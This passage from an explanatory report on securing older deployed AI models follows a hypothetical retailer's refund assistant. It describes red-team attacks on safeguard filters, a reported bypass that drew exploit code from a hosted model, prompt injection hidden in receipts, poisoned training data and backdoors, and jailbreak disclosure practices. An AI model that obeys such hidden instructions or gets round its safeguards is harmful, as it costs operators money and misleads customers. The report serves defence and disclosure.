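The researchers responded with a filter that reads each answer together with the question. To save money, they then put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, and it sends only suspicious traffic, about 5.5% of the total, to the full filter. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the successive designs. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

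| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Check on internal activity first, then a filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious attack, after 30 hours of work, but no attack answered all eight questions in enough detail. The researchers measured refusals by running the filter silently on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. At the refusal rate they measured, the service in the invented example would refuse about 500 harmless requests instead of 4,995.

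The fall in cost is the most convincing of these results. The differences in security among the last three designs are based on counts of only two, five and one serious attacks, so they could easily be due to chance. The improvement in refusals also looks smaller in the table than the drop from 0.38% suggests, because the researchers' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. The paid attackers never fully defeated the design with two filters in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

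A filter can also serve as an emergency repair. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a technique that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also found that older and weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done in response to the technique.

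The repair took less than three weeks, but the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99% figure applies to only one known technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. The company could act this fast only because Fable 5 is a hosted model.

Average refusal rates can hide large differences between users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that an older model would answer in those cases. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a rate of 100% for one programming benchmark. Security engineers might trigger the safeguards far more often than novelists.

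Developers can reduce a filter's errors after deployment without changing the main model. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the filter should block, then used them to produce new training examples and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but did not report how many the filter missed before or after the change.

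The retailer should not expect results like these. Anthropic has a research team, paid attackers and a month of traffic from a very large service, and its filters look for a narrow set of subjects. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 works, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude that defences tuned to fixed attacks often do worse against new ones. A filter that the retailer buys in 2026 and never updates will probably become less useful each year.

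### Changed instructions

The easiest repair is to rewrite the system prompt. The retailer could add a rule that its assistant must never follow instructions found in attachments. Any operator that controls the prompt can make such a change within minutes, and most of the work is retesting the assistant afterwards.

Operators can also mark material that the model should treat only as information, for example by putting special labels around each receipt. David C cites Microsoft research that found this makes prompt injection harder. But the labels and the new sentence are just more text for the model to read, so they make it less likely to obey an instruction hidden in a receipt but can't prevent it from doing so. An attacker can keep rewording the instruction until the model follows it.

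### Replacement

An operator can also replace the flawed model with another. A host can do this for all its customers overnight, and the retailer can do it for its own assistant. The retailer would have to pay someone to repeat the fine-tuning, adjust the system prompt to suit the new model, and test the whole system again. Replacement removes the old model's particular flaws from that system, but copies of the old model elsewhere still have them.

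The new model will have flaws of its own. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to take control of AI agents through hidden instructions. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 of the most capable models then available, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

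A better model can therefore make attacks much harder. An attacker who needed about 12 attempts on average against Gemini 2.5 Pro would need about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. But 200 emails cost almost nothing to send, so a retailer whose assistant could pay out large sums would still be at risk.

Replacing a model may not fix the problem of poisoned training data either. Developers often collect data from the same public web, so an old model and its successor may have learned from the same poisoned pages. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible to the same proportion of poisoned data, so moving to a larger model could make the problem worse. However, they tested no models with more than 4 billion weights and do not know whether the trend continues in models of commercial size.

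### Why operators limit what the system may do

None of these repairs reliably stops prompt injection. David C explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box meant for something else, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and other text.

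David C recommends thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a component that has special powers and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he regards language models as inherently confusable. He therefore advises designers to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to restrict what the system can do when that happens. The restrictions should be in ordinary code, which an attacker cannot override with a prompt. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

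Under one simple rule he describes, a model reading someone's material should have no more power than that person. A customer of the furniture retailer may ask for a refund but cannot grant one. So while the assistant is reading a customer's receipt, it should be able to pass on a refund request but not approve it. An instruction hidden in the receipt could then at worst produce an unjustified request.

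Government agencies give similar advice about agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little human involvement. On 1 May 2026, CISA published joint guidance with the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. For example, a phishing email could cause an email-reading agent to download malware. ASD's ACSC's summary of the guidance (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges.

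The same approach works against backdoors that nobody has found. Whatever the trigger is, the agent in the poisoning experiment does harm only when it runs a command. Hu and colleagues therefore consider controlling commands more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only commands on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm risky ones.

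These limits make the system less useful. If an employee has to approve every refund, the assistant saves the retailer less time, and an employee who approves 200 a day may stop reading the requests. Limits on actions also do little to prevent harm from what the model tells customers. If a hidden instruction or a backdoor made the assistant give customers a fraudster's phone number, a lower refund limit would not help, and the retailer would need to check the assistant's replies or replace the model.

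## How many older AI systems are in use, and how exposed are they?

Nobody has published a census of deployed AI models, so the number of older ones still in use is unknown. Developers of open-weight models cannot see who runs them, and download figures are a poor substitute because a company may download a model once and run it for three years, and an automated system may download the same model every night only for testing. The best measurements come from researchers who scan the internet for machines running AI software, but these scans cover only the systems that outsiders can reach.

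### Scans of model servers

Most of the scans look for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It answers network requests in a recognisable way, so search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines can find it. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used one of these search engines, FOFA, to look for Ollama and 14 other programs. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, tracked Ollama servers for 293 days. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) and Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* give smaller counts. The newsletter insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated a search that the security company Cisco Talos had made seven months earlier. The largest figure is in ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability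 in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), which passes on a warning from the security company Cyera.

| Source | When | Ollama servers | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 | Entries in FOFA |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once |
| insecurestack | September 2025, then April 2026 | 1,139, then over 25,000 | Results of the same query in the search engine Shodan |
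| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers that require no login |
| Malware Patrol | Undated | Over 14,000 | Publicly accessible servers |
| ThaiCERT | May 2026 | Over 300,000 | Servers potentially at risk from one flaw |

The counts differ partly because they measure different things. SentinelLABS included every server it saw during the 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. Servers seen more than 100 times made up 13% of the total but 76% of the observations. SentinelLABS puts the persistent core at 23,000 servers, which is probably a better guide to how many stay exposed for long periods. The counts also depend on how well the search engine recognises Ollama, and insecurestack attributes part of the rise from 1,139 to Shodan getting better at this.

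Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services across all 15 programs, but that total includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a programming tool that many people use for work unrelated to language models. One web domain accounted for 6,206 services on two internet addresses. The number of organisations running these services is therefore smaller than the total, perhaps much smaller.

An exposed server may still require a password. Hou and colleagues tested this by sending requests without credentials to a sample of servers for each program. About 80% of the Ollama servers responded, compared with 2.8% of those running vLLM, another program for serving models, and 0.5% of those running Open WebUI, a chat page that people often use with Ollama. If that rate holds for all the Ollama servers counted, roughly 125,000 would respond without credentials. In the Ollama sample, 57% responded to a request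 to generate text and 28% to a request to delete a model.

Ollama's design explains much of its high rate. A new installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and the program has no login. According to LeakIX, users have been asking for one since October 2023. A contributor wrote a working version in 2024, but Ollama's founder rejected it and suggested that users control access with a separate program in front of Ollama. LeakIX calls this negligence. Even if Ollama's developers added a login, servers already in use would stay open until their owners installed the new version and turned the login on.

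If the furniture retailer's server were exposed in this way, a stranger could run jobs on it at the retailer's expense or copy the fine-tuned model. The damage could be worse if the model could take actions. SentinelLABS found that 48% of servers advertised models capable of calling outside tools, but this doesn't show that anyone has connected those models to a database or a payment system.

The scans do not cover hosted models, most models embedded in devices, or servers behind a company's firewall. They would miss the retailer's server if it accepted connections only from the retailer's website. Scanners also have trouble with IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, because it has far too many addresses to check one by one. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports few exposed Ollama servers among IPv6 devices at the edges of networks, but those devices are mainly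 routers, which rarely run language models. The researchers warn against concluding that exposure is negligible elsewhere on the IPv6 internet.

### Old software and old models

None of these counts shows when an operator first deployed a system, so they cannot separate existing systems from new ones. They do include two indirect signs of age, the server software version and the model family.

The software is often out of date. In a sample of 4,400 Ollama servers, Malware Patrol found that only about 7% ran the latest stable release. The other 93% are not necessarily vulnerable, since many updates add features or fix minor bugs. LeakIX found that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it checked, or 8%, ran versions with one serious flaw from 2024, which lets an attacker take control of the server.

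A server without that flaw could still become easier to attack, even if its owner changed nothing. In May 2026, Cyera warned of another flaw in Ollama, nicknamed "Bleeding Llama". An attacker who hasn't logged in can send the server a malformed model file and read private data from its memory. ThaiCERT's figure of over 300,000 is for exposed servers, and the number running a vulnerable version may be lower.

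SentinelLABS found that the three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and that their order stayed the same however it counted them. Alibaba and Google released Qwen2 and Gemma 2 in mid-2024, so many of these servers were probably running models at least a year old by late 2025. The evidence is loose, because a family name does not identify the exact version and people keep publishing new derivatives of old models. Some of the models may also have been unused, since servers on home and telecom networks tended to hold more models than other servers but were less likely to be running one when scanned.

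SentinelLABS also found the same compressed file format on 48% of servers. It warns that a flaw in how models in a common format process text could affect a large share of them at once.

Old weights can run on current software. The retailer could load its 2023 model into this month's version of Ollama, which would fix known flaws in the server but not those in the weights. Another company might run a 2026 model on server software it hasn't updated since 2024. A rule that identified old systems only by the model's age would miss the second company's system.

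### Attacks on AI software

Attackers exploit flaws in AI software. VulnCheck, a security company, keeps a list of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company added 495 flaws to the list in the first half of 2026, including 28 in AI products such as tools for building models and automating work with agents. VulnCheck saw attackers use 10 of the 28 against vulnerable machines that it runs to observe attacks.

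Some of these attacks were on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The intruders installed cryptocurrency miners, tried to reach other machines on the network, and stole credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. They did not need to trick a model, so the age of the weights would have made no difference. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*, a second-hand account, describes an operation in which criminals searched for exposed model servers, checked that they worked, and sold access to them.

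AI products accounted for less than 6% of the flaws VulnCheck added, while website content management systems accounted for a third. These figures don't measure the number of victims, but they suggest that the retailer should worry at least as much about the software behind its online shop as about its model server.

### Vulnerabilities in new AI applications

Li and colleagues provide much more detail about how AI applications fail and whether developers fix them, but only for new uses of AI. They searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 523 applications that used System One models between 15 September and 26 November 2026. They then collected reports of security flaws from GitHub's advisory database and each project's public issue list, keeping only those about code that was connected with the model and was part of the project or a release. After removing duplicates,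 they had 1,359 vulnerabilities.

The researchers traced these to 34 root causes and grouped the causes by the stage at which the error occurred.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the request to the model | 379 | Failing to screen out sensitive data (154) |
| Sending the request and checking the answer | 402 | Mishandling credentials or sending data to the wrong recipient (141) |
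| Combining the answer with the application's own rules | 121 | Incomplete or inconsistent checks (89) |
| Choosing whether to proceed or ask a person | 84 | Proceeding although the model's check had failed (77) |
| Acting on the decision or reusing it | 373 | Skipping or misapplying a required decision (84) |

In many cases, the model worked correctly. One home-automation program used its model to choose the action that matched a request to lock the front door. The model chose the option whose description included locking, but the program turned that choice into a command to unlock the door.

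Developers started work on 1,089 of the vulnerabilities, or 80%. They did not respond to 149 reports, and they replied to another 121 but showed no sign of a fix. Of the 1,089 repairs, 755 blocked the reported attack and 198 left a way to carry it out. The other 136 worked only if whoever ran the application configured it properly. Li and colleagues conclude that 468 vulnerabilities, or 34%, had no effective fix. Adding the 136 whose fixes depended on configuration brings the total to 604, or 44%.

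These percentages do not apply to AI systems in general, because the study excludes private software and applications built only on ordinary language models. The retailer's assistant falls into both excluded groups. The oldest reports were less than 11 weeks old when collection ended, and developers may have fixed some of the flaws since. But the developers left a third of the known problems unresolved, even though most of them were still working on their projects. The retailer has little reason to expect better, because its software firm has left.

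Li and colleagues also distinguish between importing a shared library and copying sample code, a difference that becomes more important as a system ages. An ordinary update can repair an application that imports a shared library. If its developer instead copied flawed sample code, the flaw may remain after the original author has corrected the sample.

### Are older models easier to attack?

Older models are often easier to jailbreak, but age is only part of the reason. The best-known comparison is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. AISI's experts attacked two leading models released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests, in this case about the misuse of biology. They broke the older model in 10 minutes using a publicly known method, but needed over seven hours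 to invent a new jailbreak for the newer one.

That is a roughly 40-fold increase, but it comes from two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI usually found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects. It attributes the improvement to the work companies put into safety training, monitoring and fixing newly found jailbreaks. Without that work, even a very recent model could be vulnerable to a basic jailbreak that anyone could find.

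More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack either. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In the prompt injection competition that Ahmad and colleagues described, attack success rates differed 17-fold between models available at the same time. Because a newer model isn't necessarily more resistant, an operator choosing a replacement should check how each candidate performs under attack.

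AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. In February 2026, it introduced an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems.

An unchanged model becomes easier to attack over time because people keep publishing attacks. A novice may need only a few minutes to copy a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to invent. A host can add new filters, so an older hosted model may be better protected in 2026 than it was at release, but downloaded copies don't get these filters from the developer. AISI's timed tests measured jailbreaks, not prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the retailer's assistant would resist an instruction hidden in a receipt.

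### The patch wave

AI also makes it easier to find flaws in the ordinary software around a model. In May 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* that skilled people can use AI to exploit technical debt quickly and on a large scale. He expects a rush of urgent updates as developers deal with flaws that have built up over decades. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems and automate updates where possible, and cautioned that some legacy technology may no longer be viable if its owners cannot secure it. In December 2026, Peter Haigh wrote in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

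An attacker can compare a program before and after an update to work out what flaw the developer fixed, then use that flaw against anyone who has not installed the update. Kobie (2026) reports in *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* that hackers are doing this. The longer an operator goes without updating its software, the more of these flaws attackers can use against it.

The number of known flaws is rising fast. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* gives a total of 48,196 for 2025. By mid-November 2026, the year's total had passed 100,000, according to VulnCheck figures that the news site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them. Even if that share holds steady, a rise from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 doubles the number of exploited flaws that operators have to defend against, from 700 to 1,400.

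Exploitation has grown more slowly than this arithmetic implies, because the share of recorded flaws that are exploited has fallen. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts that share at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Garrity found that recorded flaws rose 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while newly exploited ones rose 10%. Over all of 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws. If the share stayed at 1.4% until mid-November 2026, this year's total would be about 1,400, nearly 60% more.

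The share could rise again. It is the number of flaws VulnCheck added to its list in a period divided by the number of all flaws recorded in that period. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so many of the flaws recorded in 2026 may not have been exploited yet. Garrity found no sign so far that flaws discovered with AI are especially dangerous. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general.

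Operators also have less time to react. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, the evidence appeared on or before the day of publication, too early for most operators to have installed a patch. The retailer's server software may be far more than 80 days out of date, because nobody has been responsible for updating it since the software firm's contract ended in 2024. The retailer can still install the missing updates, even if it keeps the 2023 weights.

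## How do operators learn of a flaw in a model they already run, and what can they do?

Ordinary software has had a system for warning operators about flaws for decades. Usually, somebody discovers a flaw and reports it to the developer, an authorised organisation gives it a public number, and the developer or a government agency publishes a notice. The operator then checks the notice against a list of what it runs, and acts. For AI models there are gaps at every step, and most of them could affect the furniture retailer, whose model nobody supports any more.

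### Reporting a flaw to the developer

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Google relies on buttons in its products that let users complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it.

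OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of weapons-related jailbreaks, but researchers must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher who signs may not be free to warn a second developer whose models have the same weakness. They are campaigning for change, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, but they quote the terms directly.

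Developers are more willing to accept reports of other AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities mentioned in vendors' policies. Flaws in the wider AI system were eligible for reporting in 91% of cases, and data poisoning and model theft in over 80%. A researcher who found a backdoor in the retailer's base model would therefore have a better chance of having the report considered than one who found a jailbreak.

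*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, which asked between 7 and 53 questions. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left other details to an open text box, although developers need to know the version and how the reporter accessed it. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

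FLARE-AI, the tool they built in response, has six required questions. It turns the answers into a report that computers can process, and the reporter can send it to many developers, agencies and databases at once. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which is how the retailer's assistant would have acquired a flaw.

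In September 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC backed public reporting of safeguard bypasses, which are ways around a model's protections against misuse. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far the methods used for software flaws could help with these bypasses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies thought bounty programmes could help keep safeguards effective after deployment. They advised developers to define a programme's scope clearly, address known weaknesses before opening it, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

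The agencies left open how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed. The same bypass might embarrass a retailer whose assistant only gives opening hours, but cost a retailer money if its assistant pays refunds.

Developers have since made some progress. After the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale for such jailbreaks. The programme and the scale cover only cyberattacks, and the programme covers only Fable 5. A researcher who found a flaw in a 2023 open-weight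 model could still use FLARE-AI, but the developer might no longer have anyone to read the report.

### Why flaws in models rarely get CVE numbers

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known security flaws. Each flaw has a number, such as CVE-2020-29380, so that researchers, suppliers and operators know they are discussing the same one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the numbers. Many of these organisations are suppliers numbering flaws in their own products. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to number it or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether it qualifies and, if so, direct somebody else to number it. The published record must name at least one product that is affected or might be.

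A flaw can get a number even if it has no fix. This includes flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, whose records are tagged "unsupported-when-assigned". The rules also forbid refusing a number solely because the product uses AI. In principle, then, a flaw in the retailer's 2023 model could get a number.

It can be hard to decide what counts as a flaw. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading private data, altering records or putting a service out of action. A jailbreak that produces an insulting poem does no such damage. A hidden instruction that triggers a refund does alter a record, but the fault may lie in the application that gave the model the power to issue refunds. The definition also mentions violations of a security policy, so some jailbreaks might qualify.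 However, under the program's rules, bypassing "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not normally count, and a developer could argue that safety training is such a technique.

Jailbreaks are also hard to count. Under the rules, two vulnerabilities are separate if each can be fixed independently. An error in a program has a location and usually a fix, but an attacker can reword a jailbreak indefinitely, and there is no separate fix for each wording. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for applications that build prompts carelessly, but jailbreaking may have a different root cause, according to the guidance reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

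NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most model flaws should not receive CVEs. When an attacker uses SQL injection to steal data, the fault lies in the application that passed on the attacker's text, not in the database. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is likewise doing what it was built to do, turning inputs into outputs. It also argues that because all models are open to the same families of attack, a CVE for one model's susceptibility would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights, because people can identify and avoid the specific file.

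This argument is persuasive for weaknesses that all models share to a similar degree. But success rates in the prompt injection competition varied 17-fold across models. If researchers found that the retailer's base model was unusually easy to control through receipts, a number would help operators learn that they were running that model and should reduce its permissions, even though nobody could repair it.

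Current practice is closer to NVIDIA's view. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour from its CVE policy, and generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers either. Customers cannot patch those servers, so they usually lose little without a CVE number, but a business may never learn that its supplier had a problem. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a draft playbook on assigning CVE numbers to AI flaws, including prompt injection. The working group that wrote it emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in the models.

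A jailbreak can still have another kind of public number. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two techniques that worked on several companies' services and gives them the single number VU#667211. There is also a specialist AI Vulnerability Database, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and notes that it does not cover deployment. Even ordinary coding errors in AI applications can lack a public number. Li and colleagues searched the CVE list for the new applications they studied and found no relevant records, possibly because the applications were only weeks old.

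Derivative models are also hard to number. Under the CVE rules, products should have the same number for a flaw if they share the vulnerable code, and different numbers otherwise. The rules do not specify whether a fine-tuned model, with all its weights slightly altered, still shares code with its parent. It may have kept the parent's flaw, lost it, or acquired a worse one, and somebody has to test it to find out. A CVE record can mark a product's status as "unknown", but nobody outside the retailer is likely to list its private copy, so the retailer would have to look for the parent's name.

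### Matching a warning to an old model

Publishing a CVE record does not notify specific operators, and the AI company does not know that the retailer exists. The company can post a notice on the model's download page, but the retailer has no reason to visit that page because the software firm downloaded the model in 2023. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges software manufacturers to have a process for handling reported flaws, but that doesn't give them a way to contact the retailer.

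The retailer therefore has to look for warnings itself among the more than 100,000 flaws recorded this year. No small company can read them all, so it needs software that compares new records with a list of its own components. According to the CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make this comparison difficult. Staff must sort the resulting false alarms by hand. Daniel Larson of CISA added that AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a number.

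A software bill of materials lists a program's components in a form that other software can search. A bill of materials for AI should also cover the model and how it was made. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes a format that links a model's weights to its settings, the code that trained it and the code that runs it. Each part has its own version and digital signature, so an operator can detect an unauthorised change.

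Those links matter when the flaw is in a tool used during training. If researchers discovered that a 2023 version of a training library had corrupted some models, an operator would need to know which library trained its model, even if the library is not installed on any of its machines. According to *TAIBOM*, two widely used formats do not relate a flaw to a model's training. SPDX attaches a CVE number to individual files or packages, and CycloneDX attaches one to components. Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, contain no CVE information.

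The retailer can reconstruct part of such a list by recording the server software and its version, the system prompt, the databases the assistant reads and the assistant's permissions. These items are also most of what the UK Code's inventory provision requires. Any record of the libraries the software firm used in 2023 or of the base model's training data is probably lost.

The most useful missing detail is the exact name and version of the base model, because a warning would use that name. If the software firm renamed the file "assistant-final", a hash will not identify the base model, since fine-tuning changed the weights and therefore the hash. The settings and vocabulary files stored with the weights may narrow down the candidates, and an old invoice or email from the firm might name the model. The retailer should look for these now, while the firm's former staff can still be found.

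### Controls for a model that cannot be changed

An operator that cannot repair its model can add controls around it to compensate. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling models in use and found commercial technology in production for 15 of them. He based his ratings on evidence from large providers, so a furniture shop would have to assemble its own versions. He also found that fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. Even if the software firm's fine-tuning in 2023 weakened the base model's safety training, a refund limit enforced by ordinary code would still apply.

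The main controls protect against different things, and a programmer can get any of them wrong. The failures marked with an asterisk in the table come from applications that Li and colleagues examined.

| Control | What it does for the retailer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Stops the assistant from granting refunds or reading other customers' orders | A list of permitted commands overlooked a symbol that let a harmless-looking one overwrite a login key* |
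| Isolation | Keeps an intruder on the assistant's server away from payroll and stock systems | The assistant still needs a connection to the order database |
| Human approval | Lets an employee stop a suspicious refund | A program allowed a deletion without asking the user when its request to the model was rejected* |
| Rate limits | Restrict repeated attempts and the total paid out in a day | Callers forged the information that the program used to tell them apart* |
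| Logging | Helps staff notice an attack and find its victims | Nobody reads the logs |

The best evidence for these controls comes from systems that lacked them. Of the 1,359 vulnerabilities in the study, 276 could have a severe effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Inadequate limits on resource use accounted for 11% of all the vulnerabilities but 25% of the severe ones, more than any other type. Incomplete enforcement of an application's own rules came second, with 16% of the severe ones. These figures show where serious flaws are concentrated in one new class of application, but the retailer can't use them to work out how many attacks a given limit would prevent.

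For refunds, though, the retailer can work out the most it could lose:

maximum loss = largest refund × refunds allowed per day × days until somebody notices

If the assistant can pay up to 40 refunds of £50 a day, an attack that goes unnoticed for 30 days could cost £60,000. With a limit of 10 refunds of £20 a day and an employee who checks the log every evening, the operator could lose at most £200. These limits hold however often the attack works, provided they are in code that the model cannot change.

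The retailer also needs to test the controls. Li and colleagues found 43 reports that developers had answered and closed without a verified repair. In the case of the forged rate limits, the developer who closed the report acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the necessary firewall rule was active. In 49 cases, an application reused an earlier approval without properly checking that it applied to the new action. The retailer should therefore check that the program doesn't treat an employee's approval of a £10 refund as permission for the next refund.

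### A new flaw in the assistant's base model

Suppose in January 2027 a researcher finds that the retailer's base model is unusually likely to obey text formatted as a company policy notice. The researcher reports the flaw through FLARE-AI to the AI company and a coordination centre. The AI company confirms the flaw but will not produce a new version of a model it discontinued years ago. The centre publishes a warning that names the model and describes the flaw in general terms, without the exact wording that triggers it.

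The retailer's head of technology sees the warning only if she follows the centre's notices, and realises it is relevant only if she knows which model she has. Suppose she found the model's name on an old invoice from the software firm. She now knows that the parent model has the flaw, but the assistant is a derivative and may not share it. To test this, she makes a copy of the assistant that cannot pay refunds and sends it 40 false receipts containing invented policy notices. The copy tries to grant a refund for nine of them.

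If it had granted none, that would be weaker evidence of safety than she might think, because a model that obeys 7% of such receipts would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 40 tests. Her invented notices may also be less effective than the researcher's. Without the original wording, it is sensible to treat a clean result as encouraging and add the controls anyway.

Next, she has to find out what a false instruction could make the assistant do. The inventory shows that it reads attachments from anyone and can pay £50 without approval, so that afternoon she removes its ability to pay and has staff review each request. She then looks for earlier attacks. The logs cover only a few weeks because the retailer began logging in December 2026, but the payment records go back to 2023, so she can search those for refunds without a matching return or complaint.

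She has not repaired the flaw, and the assistant may still give customers false information when a document contains instructions to do so. But an attacker can no longer use the flaw to take money directly. The work took a day or two, and an inventory compiled beforehand made most of it possible.

### Does publishing an unrepairable flaw help attackers?

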